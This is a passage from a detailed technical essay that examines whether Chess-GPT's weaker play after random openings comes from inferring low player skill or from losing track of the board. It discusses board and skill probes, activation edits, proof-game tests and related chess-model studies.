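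The window is a poor imitation of a corrupted history, though, because it hides real moves, whereas a random opening leaves every move visible. The loss was also only 1.9 percentage points with 200,000 training games, and Chess-GPT trained on 80 times as many. Results with the window may understate how much old moves matter, because stacked layers can pass along some information from moves outside it. Even so, these figures are not evidence of a loss of playing strength as large as the one Karvonen measured. A shorter window would also remove evidence about the players' skill, so testing playing strength with one could not separate the two explanations.

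Another result in the same paper is better evidence for shortcuts. Toshniwal and colleagues asked the networks to move a different piece from the one the player had moved, always one with at least one legal move. With full access to the history, the share of legal answers fell from 97.7 to 91.9 percent in the network trained on the most games, and from 74.0 to 65.5 percent in the one trained on the fewest. Both tests used the same game histories, so the evidence about the players' skill was the same. The networks seem to follow the rules better for moves that people would actually consider. In a real game, however, a model chooses which piece to move and can avoid many of the ones it handles less well.

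The paper also has evidence that transformers can tolerate some changes in their input. In one version, the researchers trained the network with a letter for the piece type added to a random share of the moves, then tested it on records with no letters. With the smallest training set, this raised legal answers from 74.0 to 88.4 percent. Most moves in training had no letter, so a missing letter gave no information about the game, whereas a missing plus sign always had. A network may therefore handle an unusual input if its training included enough variation of that kind, but Chess-GPT's training games contained hardly any play like that in a random opening.

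### A chess engine that depends on history

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose neural network reaches ratings above 2,600 on Lichess without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) wanted to study how the network responds to single positions, but its input also included earlier boards from the game, making eight boards in all. They tried replacing the history with blanks, copies of the current board, and an invented sequence of legal but meaningless positions. The network's output did not change significantly in most cases, but in some it changed a lot "for unclear reasons".

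Inference about human skill is a poor explanation for Leela's sensitivity to odd histories. Leela learned to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine, so its training did not reward playing worse after weak moves. If Leela's choice of move can depend on an odd history, a similar dependence in Chess-GPT is not enough to show that it estimates anyone's skill.

The comparison is limited because Jenner and colleagues report that the output changed, but not that the moves got worse. They also don't say how often it changed or which kinds of replacement history caused the large changes. Blank boards and repeated copies are impossible in a real game, so they resemble the missing plus sign more than a random opening. The invented legal sequence is the closest match to a random opening.

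Leela also receives the current board directly, so it cannot represent a knight that isn't there, as a model reading PGN might. At most, its behaviour is evidence for the other form of breakdown, in which a network has the right position but an odd history disturbs its choice of move. But this disturbance may come from a sensible use of the history rather than a breakdown. Jenner and colleagues note that the opponent's last move can help reveal a threat, and a network that uses this clue will make mistakes when the clue is false.

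Researchers fine-tuned Leela to give the same output with or without the game history. The new version did as well as the original on puzzles and played evenly against it, so Leela had not needed the history to play at full strength. The same fine-tuning would not work on Chess-GPT, because the moves are its only source of information about the position.

Estimating the players' skill from the game history would also have improved Chess-GPT's predictions in training, but it would not have helped Leela. The two networks may therefore depend on history for different reasons, so Leela's behaviour doesn't show how much of Chess-GPT's 420-point drop comes from a breakdown on out-of-distribution input.

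## Whether the board or the history causes the drop

Skill inference can explain Chess-GPT's weaker play after a random opening only if the move history causes it. But random moves also change the board, and the model might play badly from the resulting position no matter how the game reached it.

A lower win rate alone does not show whether the board or the history caused the drop. Random moves may leave the model in a lost position, or put one side so far ahead that which player is stronger hardly affects the result. They may also produce positions that are harder for anyone who learned chess from ordinary games. In each case, the model's score could fall even if it used the history only to work out where the pieces are.

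Let $S(b, h)$ be the model's average score from board $b$ after history $h$. A random opening replaces an ordinary board and history with a strange board $b'$ and a corrupted history $h'$. Now suppose there is another corrupted history, $h^*$, that leads to the ordinary board $b$. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$S(b,h) - S(b',h') = \big[S(b,h) - S(b,h^*)\big] + \big[S(b,h^*) - S(b',h')\big]$$

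The first bracket is how much worse the model plays when the history is corrupted but the board stays the same. The second is how much worse it plays on a strange board than on an ordinary one when both histories are corrupted. Karvonen measured only the sum of these two effects.

### Two Stockfish engines after random moves

In an online discussion of Chess-GPT, a commenter pointed out that 20 random moves might push any game towards an even result, and suggested testing ordinary chess programs the same way. Karvonen then had two levels of Stockfish play each other after 0, 20 or 40 random moves, with 5,000 games per condition and a hundredth of a second per move. The table gives the stronger engine's score, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, and the Elo rating lead that score implies.

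| Engines | No random moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2% (+254) | 81.2% (+254) | 77.9% (+219) |
| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5% (+111) | 72.8% (+171) | 67.5% (+127) |

After 20 random moves, level 2 scored exactly as well against level 0 as before, and level 15 scored better against level 9. Twenty random moves therefore do not remove the stronger player's advantage, and Chess-GPT's drop does not happen to every chess player.

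Karvonen wrote that he was not sure what to make of the results. The stronger engine always had White, which complicates the comparison. After ten random moves by each side, there are often pieces that the opponent can take for nothing, and White gets the first chance to take one. This might explain why level 15 did better after 20 random moves.

The advantage of moving first could also hide a real shift in the score towards 50 percent. If random moves took 60 rating points off the stronger engine's lead and moving first gave 60 back, the engine's score would not change. Giving each engine White in half the games would have removed most of this problem. The advantage of moving first would have helped Chess-GPT when it played White and hurt it when it played Black.

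A more serious limitation is that Stockfish is a poor stand-in for Chess-GPT. Stockfish searches thousands of continuations to find a move, which works on strange boards too. Chess-GPT doesn't search this way, so a strange board could hurt its play without affecting Stockfish's. A network that learned from human games but receives the board directly would be a closer comparison.

Networks can at least learn to follow the rules on boards unlike those in their training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), a transformer learned to make legal moves on ordinary boards first and on out-of-distribution boards later. By the end of training, its legal-move accuracy was almost perfect on both. But a legal move can still be a bad one, so this result is only weak evidence about playing strength.

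In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested how well general language models play on boards produced partly by random moves. Each model played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. The model could look up the board and the legal moves but received no history. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, won every game at its medium setting. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not, blundered on 31.3 percent of its moves, meaning that each of those moves lowered its chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points.

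GPT-4.1-mini played badly on strange boards even though it had no game history from which to infer a weak player, so bad play on such boards is not by itself evidence of skill inference. The model may blunder just as often on ordinary boards, which Kolasani and colleagues did not use for comparison.

### The same board by an absurd route

In September 2023, Carlini ran an experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in which he kept the board the same and changed only the moves that led to it. This measured the equivalent of the first bracket above.

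Carlini started with the Lichess puzzle database, which contains 3.5 million positions from real games and the correct sequence of moves for each. The database gives only the current board, but the model plays well only when it reads a whole game. Each puzzle links to its original game, so he took about 0.1 percent of all Lichess games and looked for puzzles that came from them. This gave him several thousand puzzles with complete game records.

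A program then gave the model the game record up to the puzzle, played the opponent's reply to the model's move, and prompted the model for its next move. The model solved a puzzle only if it got every move right. An illegal move counted as a failure, just like a wrong legal move.

Carlini then needed a different history for the same board. A legal game that ends in a chosen position is called a proof game, and finding one is hard in general. He used an existing program, proofgame, to find them and checked that its games ended in the right positions. The games were absurd. In the one he shows, a player loses the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight, and then gives the knight away.

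With the absurd histories, the model was "only half as good" at solving the puzzles.

The best move in chess depends only on the current state of the game. According to Monroe and colleagues, this state includes the board, whose turn it is, which special moves are still available, and the counts that decide certain draws. A proof game could change some of this, for example by moving a king and bringing it back, which removes its right to castle. Carlini does not say whether he checked for such differences, but they would change the answer to few puzzles. For nearly all the puzzles, the correct moves and the difficulty of finding them were the same under both histories, so a strange board cannot explain the lower success rate.

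Accuracy on each move probably fell by less than half. Carlini's three example puzzles each require two or three moves from the solver. If the model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves a puzzle of $k$ moves with probability $p^k$. The success rate then halves when $p$ falls by about 29 percent for two-move puzzles, or 21 percent for three-move puzzles. For example, a model that used to find 80 percent of the moves in two-move puzzles would still find 57 percent.

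Memorization may also account for a little of the difference. The real games were public, so the model may have seen some of them in training and could have recalled the winning move when the human player found it. But Carlini had played a few dozen games against the model in positions that had never occurred online, and it still played remarkably well, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of a drop by half.

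### Why the result fits both explanations

Carlini's two readings match the two explanations. The model may have adapted to an opponent who seemed weak, or the confusing moves may have damaged its internal representation of the board.

His experiment cannot decide between these readings because the proof games are both badly played and unusual, so either reading predicts fewer solved puzzles. The program that generates them searches for any legal route to the position, without favoring good moves or moves that people play. A player who gives away a queen looks weak, so a model that infers skill would play worse. A game in which someone promotes to a knight and then gives it away is also unlike almost anything in the training data, which could cause the model to break down.

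The routes may also differ from the real games in other ways. For example, a proof game may be shorter than the original, so the same position may appear with a different move number.

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's training data is also uncertain, which matters for skill inference. OpenAI's Superalignment team reported that the chess games it included in GPT-4's pretraining data were only by players rated 1,800 or higher. Karvonen guessed that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on a similar collection. If he is right, that collection contained few weak players, and imitating even the weakest of them would not obviously halve the model's success on puzzles. The training data may still have included games by weaker players from elsewhere on the web. This problem does not apply to Chess-GPT, because the Lichess games it was trained on included many weaker players.

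Counting illegal moves separately would have helped distinguish the two explanations, since skill inference does not predict them. The 2023 blog post *Debunking the Chessboard* describes 73 games in which the same model played Stockfish after random first moves, and concludes that the model can play whole games legally even after strange openings. Its board tracking therefore does not always fail. But random first moves also change the board, so these games do not repeat Carlini's test.

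As in Balogh and Jelasity's tests, some failures may be predicted resignations rather than illegal moves. The model failed to produce a legal move in 70 of 439 ordinary games against Stockfish. In 49 of those 70, it wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White. It was playing Black in all but one of the 49, and Stockfish usually judged its position to be lost, so a resignation was often a sensible prediction, though a puzzle test would count it as a failure.

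Results by puzzle difficulty would also help distinguish the two explanations. Lichess rates puzzles roughly by how often people solve them, so the Elo formula can approximate what skill inference predicts. Suppose the absurd history makes the model play like someone rated 1,400 instead of 1,800. Its success rate would fall only from 99.7 to 96.9 percent on puzzles rated 800, but from 50 to 9 percent on puzzles rated 1,800. A model that had lost track of the pieces would fail many of the easy puzzles too. An equal proportional loss at every level of difficulty would therefore count against skill inference.

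### When the model can see the board

A history can mislead a model about the position only if the model has to work out the position from it. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 with and without the move history. They always gave it the board in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that describes a single position, and in half of the conditions they also listed the legal moves. They measured how often the model chose a legal move and how often it chose one of Stockfish's top three moves.

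| History given with the board | Legal moves, no list | Top-three moves, no list | Legal moves, with list | Top-three moves, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 28.4% | 98.2% | 25.0% |
| List of moves by start and end square | 70.2% | 26.2% | 97.2% | 29.0% |
| PGN | 75.4% | 34.5% | 97.0% | 28.7% |

Liu and colleagues describe the effect of the history as a fluctuation of 1 to 5 percent. That is true of most of the table, but when the model wasn't given the list of legal moves, PGN raised the share of legal moves by 7.0 percentage points and the share of top-three moves by 6.1. They think PGN helped because it resembles the chess records in the model's training data. If this test used 1,000 positions, as their main test of this kind did, differences of up to about 4 points could be chance, but both gains from PGN are larger.

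Much of the play in these histories was probably poor. Liu and colleagues took their test positions from games in their own competition. No language model in it beat an engine that imitates amateur players, and some lost to a player that moved at random. If GPT-4.1 had inferred from the histories that the players were weak and imitated them, the history should have made its moves worse. Instead, its top-three rate rose in three of the four comparisons and fell by only 2.2 points in the other.

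This is some evidence against skill inference in GPT-4.1, but it does not easily apply to Chess-GPT. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions, and the prompt told it that it was an expert chess player and asked for the best move. Chess-GPT learned only to continue game records. The histories were also real, with no absurd moves inserted.

Taking away the board had a larger effect than taking away the history. Liu and colleagues tested the same positions in a condition called Blindfold, which gave the models only the moves. In the tests that didn't list the legal moves, o3's top-three rate fell from 62.0 to 43.5 percent. The share of legal moves from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, fell from 82.5 to 44.6 percent. When asked to write out the board from the moves, DeepSeek-R1 got 5 of 100 positions completely right.

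GPT-4.1 made about as many legal moves without the board as with it, but its top-three rate fell from 29.3 to 20.2 percent. Liu and colleagues found that it often continued from the last move in the conversation. They describe this as closer to guessing a move than to reconstructing the board.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), the choice of input mattered less. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B each performed about the same whether the model learned chess from FEN, PGN or both. The paper presents other evidence that these models know little about chess, and a model that already plays badly when given the board has less room to get worse without it.

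Together with Carlini's result, these tests suggest that an odd history does the most harm when it is the model's only source for the position. This fits well with the model losing track of the board. But besides being given the board, GPT-4.1 was trained and instructed differently from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, and either difference could make it less likely to imitate weak players.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of Carlini's same-board test on a later language model. One reason may be that puzzle tests now usually give the position in FEN, as Frisoni and colleagues note, so there is no history to corrupt. Jenner and colleagues ran the closest experiment on Leela, but Leela receives the board directly and was not trained to imitate people.

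Nobody appears to have run the test on Chess-GPT either, although Karvonen has published the model and a proof-game program could supply the histories. Without that test, we cannot tell how much of the 420-point drop would remain if Chess-GPT reached ordinary boards through equally absurd moves.

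## Whether the model still knows where the pieces are

Under skill inference, Chess-GPT predicts what a weak player would do on the current board, which requires an accurate internal record of where the pieces are. If skill inference fully explains the drop, the model should track the pieces about as well after a random opening as in an ordinary game. Its internal board should contain more errors after a random opening if the drop comes from a failure of board tracking.

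### Reading the board from the activations

Karvonen's board probe has a separate classifier for each of the 64 squares, which labels the square as empty or as one of 12 kinds of piece. He labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of white and black, because earlier work on Othello had found that a network represented the board from the point of view of the player to move. He therefore needed one set of 64 classifiers for White's moves and another for Black's. He trained them on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 others, none of which the model had seen in training.

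In these ordinary games, the best probe got 99.1 percent of squares right on the smaller model and 99.6 percent on the larger one. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model, and the larger model first reached similar accuracy at layer 12 of 16. Both models therefore seem to finish computing the board position about three-quarters of the way through, which leaves a few layers for selecting a move.

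These accuracies sound better than they are, because one wrong square can be enough to ruin a move. If a probe gets each square right with probability $a$, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right with probability $a^{64}$:

$$0.996^{64} \approx 0.77, \qquad 0.992^{64} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.991^{64} \approx 0.56$$

Karvonen's paper gives the probe's accuracy by square but not by whole board. At 99.6 percent per square, the probe on the larger model gets about 0.26 squares wrong per board. If these errors were independent, nearly one board in four would contain at least one. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because errors tend to come in pairs. A probe that puts a knight on the wrong square usually also misreads the square where the knight really stands. If errors always came in pairs, about 88 percent of boards would be fully correct.

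Empty squares also raise probe accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity found that their probe on a model trained on Lichess games classified 97.0 percent of all squares correctly, but only 91.8 percent of squares that held a piece or that the probe predicted held one. Their probes became worse at locating pieces as games went on, but overall accuracy stayed high because more squares were empty.

On the other hand, the model may represent the board more accurately than the probe's results suggest. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer move predictor on 94 million Lichess games. The moves it ranked highest were legal 99.9 percent of the time, but their best linear probes got only 95 percent of squares right, or about three errors per board. A model can play a legal move even if it has a few squares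 wrong, but one that typically had three wrong would probably play more than one illegal move in a thousand.

A probe trained on ordinary games could fail on the unusual games that random openings produce, even if the network still represented the position correctly.

### Deleting a piece from the internal board

Karvonen tested whether the internal board affects the model's moves. In each of 5,000 positions, he found the piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the residual stream, leaving the game record unchanged. If the model uses the internal board, it should then play as if the piece were gone.

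Karvonen sampled five moves per position and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. Before the edit, only 40.5 percent of the larger model's moves were legal, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised the share to 92.0 percent. For the smaller model, the share rose from 41.0 to 90.4 percent. When he tuned the edit's strength separately for each move, he could reach about 98 percent.

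Davis and colleagues got a similar result with their own model in nearly 500,000 edits. Deleting the piece raised the share of the model's probability on legal continuations for the edited board from 41.0 to 88.8 percent. Adding a random direction of the same size left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75 percent of the time, so the effect depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the network. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found that the edit succeeded 92 percent of the time at a suitable strength, but that the range of suitable strengths was narrow and changed over the game.

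Balogh and Jelasity doubt that the board a probe reads has much influence on the next move. They calculated which change to the activations would most improve the probe's reading of the board, and which would most improve the prediction of the next move. The two directions were almost at right angles. They also had White choose moves that maximised the probe's error, but this was a poor way to provoke illegal moves. When the Lichess model played an illegal move in that test, the move was also illegal on the probe's board 81 percent of the time.

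Both findings can be true because they concern different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, by which time the network has already used its internal board. Davis and colleagues found that edits worked best between layers 3 and 7 of 12 and less well after that. The deletion experiments are the better evidence on whether the model uses this board, because they changed it and observed the moves, but they all used ordinary games.

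### Board tracking after random moves

The most direct test would be to measure two things after random openings: how accurately a probe recovers the board from Chess-GPT's activations, and what percentage of the model's moves are legal. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published either figure. Karvonen says he kept his steered models above 98 percent legal moves, but he doesn't say whether he checked this after random openings.

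Balogh and Jelasity's tests provide the closest substitute for the legal-move rate. Their model failed in 20.3 percent of games that began with 20 random half-moves and in which White then played the model's own preferred legal moves. In the same test after ordinary openings, games lasted another 85 half-moves on average, and the model made about 42 of them. If games after random openings were about as long, the model failed roughly once in every 210 of its own moves. Some of those failures were wrong predictions that the game had ended.

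Failures at that rate would explain only part of Chess-GPT's drop. If the larger Chess-GPT model lost an extra fifth of its games through illegal moves after random openings, its score would fall from 69.6 to about 55 percent. Karvonen measured 16.7 percent, so most of the drop would have to come from bad legal moves. This is a rough estimate, since Chess-GPT is smaller and reads PGN, which makes board tracking harder. A legal move can also be bad because the model has misplaced a piece, so a high rate of legal moves would not prove that the internal board is correct.

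Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, measured board tracking separately from move choice. They trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the full state of the game after every move, using 75 labels that cover the 64 squares and details such as whose turn it is and who can still castle. They tested the networks on 10,000 new human games and 10,000 games of random legal moves. The table gives the results for their transformers.

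| Parameters | Whole state correct, human games | Single labels correct, random games | Whole state correct, random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 26.7% | 85.4% | 2.6% |
| 8 million | 74.4% | 92.5% | 8.6% |
| 18 million | 99.86% | 99.05% | 59.5% |
| 37 million | 99.96% | 99.33% | 72.9% |

The 18-million-parameter transformer tracked human games almost perfectly, but in random games it got only 59.5 percent of whole states right. It still got 99.05 percent of single labels right in those random games, so accuracy by square can be very high even when the model often gets some part of the state wrong.

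Much of this gap comes from game length, though. The random games averaged 328 half-moves, compared with 69 for the human games. Walker and Lyons also tested four network designs, including the transformer, on random games cut to the same lengths as the human ones. The designs got between 92.5 and 98.1 percent of whole states right at around 18 million parameters, and between 96.6 and 99.0 percent at around 40 million. Errors were still tens of times more common than in human games, but they affected only a few states in a hundred.

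Every combination of start and end square in the random games also occurred in the training games. The extra errors therefore came from familiar moves in unfamiliar sequences, as the distribution-shift explanation predicts. But these games consisted entirely of random moves, whereas a random opening has only about 20 random half-moves. Networks of about Chess-GPT's size can evidently learn to track most boards through a stretch of random play from human games alone.

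It is less clear whether Chess-GPT learned to track the board through random moves. Walker and Lyons trained their networks to predict the correct state after every move, and the moves in their input included the starting square. Chess-GPT had neither advantage, so its tracking after a random opening is probably worse than theirs. Still, their results make it unlikely that ten turns of random moves would leave it with little information about where the pieces are.

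### Whether the route to a position leaves a trace

Davis and colleagues describe their model's residual stream as "path-independent", meaning that its activations depend on the current board and not on the moves that led to it. If this were strictly true, the model would make the same prediction after every history that ended in the same position. Any drop in its play after a corrupted history would then be due to the position reached, not to signs of weak players in the earlier moves or to how unusual those moves were.

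Their evidence is much weaker than that. They took 200,000 move sequences and kept the boards that at least ten different sequences had reached. They compared the model's activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. At the last layer, the average similarity between sequences with the same board was 0.70 higher than between sequences in general. The difference was 0.54 at layer 7 and only 0.24 at layer 1.

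These results show that activations are more alike for the same board reached by different routes than for randomly chosen boards, but they don't rule out an effect of the route. Randomly chosen boards differ in how far the game has gone and which pieces are left, so even a model that represents the position only crudely would produce a gap. A harder test would check whether activations for one board reached by two different routes are more alike than activations for boards that differ by a single piece and were reached by similar routes.

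Activations can also be highly similar and still differ in ways that matter. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of $c$ differ by $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times that length, which is 0.32 when $c$ is 0.95. In Davis and Sukthankar's experiments, changing the normalised activations by 0.3 times their length was typically enough to delete a piece. This test could therefore easily miss a change in the model's estimate of the players' skill.

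The histories were also ordinary. A board reached by ten or more of 200,000 sequences is very likely from the opening, where players often reach the same position through the same moves in a different order. Such histories give nearly the same evidence of the players' skill and are equally familiar to the model. Davis and colleagues did not compare a normal history with an absurd one, so their result does not conflict with Carlini's finding that an absurd history halved GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's success on puzzles.

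Balogh and Jelasity report evidence that activations depend on more than the board. Many of their models suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 half-moves, the limit in their training data. They conclude that the way these models represent the board depends on the game's length. However, the models were never trained on longer sequences, which could cause the same failure even if they represented the board well up to that point.

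### Bad moves on a correctly tracked board

Even if the model tracked the board perfectly, distribution shift could still explain its worse play, because the model could fail to judge an unusual position or choose a good move in it. Similarly, when the plus sign that marks a check is missing, Chess-GPT can detect the check from the moves but still often fails to respond to it.

Models that receive the board directly can be used to study these later steps, because they don't have to reconstruct it. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on positions labelled with Stockfish's best move. Its input was the current board in FEN, not a list of moves, so their results concern unusual positions rather than unusual histories. They removed from the training data every position reachable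 only by promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens, and tested the model on such positions.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the excluded sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

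The model did almost as well on the unusual puzzles as on ordinary ones, completely solving 54.7 percent of them compared with 58.8 percent. On the boards full of knights, it still made mostly legal moves but almost never chose Stockfish's top-ranked move. Part of this contrast arises because a puzzle normally has one good move, while a side with a dozen extra knights may have many ways to win. A good move that Stockfish ranks second still counts as a miss.

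Whole games avoid that problem. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, which makes memorized openings useless. Mészáros and colleagues entered their model in tournaments against Stockfish levels 0 to 4. In standard chess it finished third of six, about 340 rating points above level 0. In Chess960, 99.4 percent of its moves were legal, but it finished fifth, only about 117 points above level 0. Its lead over level 0 shrank by more than 200 points even though it had the correct board on every move.

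*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports a larger fall for a 9-million-parameter transformer that also receives the board directly. The model was rated 2,054 at standard blitz chess on Lichess, but only 1,539 at Chess960 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the fall to distribution shift. The two ratings come from different pools of players, so the 515-point difference doesn't exactly measure lost strength. The model from Mészáros and colleagues had almost the same Lichess rating in both games, 1,550 and 1,571. They suggest that human opponents also depend on familiar openings, so Chess960 weakens both sides, whereas Stockfish searches for moves the same way in either game.

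Skill inference is a poor explanation for these falls. Both models learned from Stockfish's judgements instead of human moves, and neither received a history from which to estimate anyone's skill. Yet both lost hundreds of rating points when the pieces were arranged in an unfamiliar way, a loss of the same order as the larger Chess-GPT model's 420. Chess960 is an imperfect stand-in for a random opening, which begins from the normal setup but leaves pieces undefended and kings exposed. Still, even if a probe found Chess-GPT's internal board intact after a random opening, much of the drop could come from poor judgement of a strange position.

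## What a skill probe shows on a corrupted history

If skill inference explains the worse play, Chess-GPT's activations should contain a low estimate of the players' skill as well as an accurate representation of the board. Karvonen looked for this estimate with a second linear probe, trained on players' ratings instead of piece positions.

### How the probe works

His first probe predicted the White player's rating as a number. It read the activations between turns 25 and 35, because skill is hard to judge early in a game. Its average error was 150 rating points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most players in the data had ratings between 1,550 and 1,900, so even a guess in the middle of that range would rarely be far off.

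Karvonen then trained a probe to classify White players as rated below 1,550 or above 2,050, leaving out those in between. It works like the board probes but gives only two probabilities, for "low" and "high". In his public code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, the groups are the bottom and top sixths of the players, so guessing would be right about half the time. The code reads the activations at the full stop after each move number, just before White moves.

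| Network | Accuracy, trained network | Accuracy, untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |

An earlier version, with cut-offs at 1,516 and 2,029, got 89 percent on the larger trained network and 66 percent on an untrained one, so the result does not depend much on the exact cut-offs.

The skill probe was most accurate at the final layer, whereas the board probes were most accurate at earlier layers. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network estimates skill while it works out the board and a range of possible moves, and that this estimate then influences which move it selects in the last layers.

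### The result on random openings

Karvonen then ran the probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it labelled the White player as low-skill in 99.4 percent of them. His post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, concludes that the model was predicting the next character of a low-skill game. The paper more cautiously describes the result as added evidence for this explanation.

The prediction could have failed. If the probe had labelled half of these games as high-skill, skill inference would have been in trouble.

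The probe labeled random-opening games low-skill even more often than it does games by real weak players, assuming its 90.5 percent accuracy is about the same for weak and strong players. If its scores also follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every group, the average game by a weak player is 1.31 standard deviations into the low-skill side, and the average random-opening game is about twice as far, at 2.51. Skill inference can explain this, since random moves include more blunders than weak players make. But an input far outside the training data could also get an extreme score.

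Karvonen does not say at which turn he read the probe in these games, or who played the moves after the opening. If he read it straight after the random moves, he used it at about turn 10, although it was trained on turns 25 to 35. If he read it later, the players may well have been Chess-GPT and Stockfish level 0, both of which he rates below 1,550. In that case "low" could have been the correct label for White even without a random opening, although the rating scales differ.

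The missing baseline is the probe's result on games between the same players from the normal starting position. If the probe labelled 95 percent of those games as low-skill, the random openings would have raised that share very little.

### A probe with only two answers

The probe has to label every game as low-skill or high-skill, because it has no third option. Let $x$ be the activations and $w$ the probe's weights for "low" minus its weights for "high". Then

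$$P(\text{low}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

The probe labels even a meaningless input, because any list of 512 numbers gives some value of $w \cdot x$. Karvonen trained the probe only on human games, and his code kept only those of at least 365 characters, or about 33 turns. That removes games in which someone blundered early and resigned, so the probe's examples of weak play were probably milder than average.

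Now suppose a random opening changes the activations by roughly the same amount $d$ in every game. The score becomes

$$w \cdot (x + d) = w \cdot x + w \cdot d$$

If $w \cdot d$ is large and positive, the probe labels nearly every game as low-skill, even if $d$ has nothing to do with skill. The agreement between 4,000 games is then much weaker evidence, because they all share one cause. An arbitrary shift would land on the low-skill side about half the time, while a shift caused by skill inference would almost always land there. The 99.4 percent result therefore favours skill inference over a large arbitrary shift by only about two to one.

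A more plausible alternative is that the probe reads features that usually go with weak play, such as undefended pieces or a king stuck in the middle of the board. Random openings have plenty of both. The network might represent these features because they help it predict moves, without combining them into an estimate of skill. Karvonen acknowledged in his first post that the probe might be picking up a feature that is mostly correlated with skill. The 99.4 percent result doesn't distinguish this alternative from skill inference, because both predict it equally strongly.

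A breakdown in board tracking could also produce a low-skill label. If the network represents a bishop on the wrong square, a sensible move by White may look like a blunder on its internal board. The network would then have inferred a weak player because of its own tracking error.

### What the untrained network reveals

An untrained network has learned nothing about chess, so a probe that reaches 70 percent accuracy on its activations must be using surface features of the text. Those activations are a random mixture of the characters so far and their places in the record. Captures and checks each add a character to the record, so even its length before turn 25 depends slightly on how the game went.

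If guessing is right half the time, the probe on the larger trained network beats guessing by 40.5 percentage points, and the probe on its untrained copy beats it by 19.3. A probe can therefore get almost half of the advantage from a network that has had no training. Karvonen was surprised that skill probes on untrained networks became more accurate at deeper layers, and he did not find out why.

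The rest of the advantage comes from training. A test file in Karvonen's code lists the probe accuracies expected from a short run on the 8-layer model: between 64 and 66 percent at the first three layers, 71 percent at the fourth, 82 percent at the fifth and about 88 percent at the last two. The first three layers are therefore no more useful to the probe than an untrained network. Accuracy improves in the middle layers, where the network also computes most of the board state. This is what one would expect if judging skill requires some understanding of the moves.

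This is good evidence that Chess-GPT computes something closely related to skill in ordinary games. It does not show whether the label on random openings came from the learned features or the surface features.

### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Research on other language models gives reasons to distrust a probe outside its training data. The closest comparison is *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), which tested probes for language learners' proficiency. The probes' performance dropped by 37.9 percent out of distribution. The paper argues that the probes had tended to learn incidental features, such as a text's topic and language. The equivalent in chess might be the choice of opening, which differs between weak and strong players but is not itself a measure of skill.

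Probes for truth have a similar problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to recognise true statements failed on simple changes such as negation. Input length may matter too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which is a concern if Karvonen used his probe at turn 10.

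A probe can also fail when the information is still in the activations. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The probes partly separated correct from incorrect answers when their training and test data matched, but hardly at all when they were trained on a different task. Linear probes trained separately on each kind of data still worked well, so the information remained but its relation to the activations had changed. In Chess-GPT, the direction that separates weak from strong players in ordinary games might therefore represent something else after a random opening.

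A probe can keep working under distribution shift. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe trained once detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, and it kept this advantage in all six models when the test changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference, one at a time. A random opening is probably a harder test because it changes the position, the sequence of moves and the evidence about the players at once.

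### Whether the network uses the estimate

Even a probe that reads skill correctly would not show that the skill estimate causes the weak moves. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the limitations of probes. Karvonen cites it for the advice to follow a probe with an intervention on the activations, and did so with the skill vector.

The probe could also label a game as low-skill because distribution shift has led the network to predict bad moves, rather than because the network has inferred low skill. This is possible because the probe works best at the final layer, where the activations largely determine the network's next prediction. The effect is limited because at the full stop the network is predicting only one character, such as "N" for a knight move. Probing the fifth layer of the smaller model would reduce the problem but would be somewhat less accurate.

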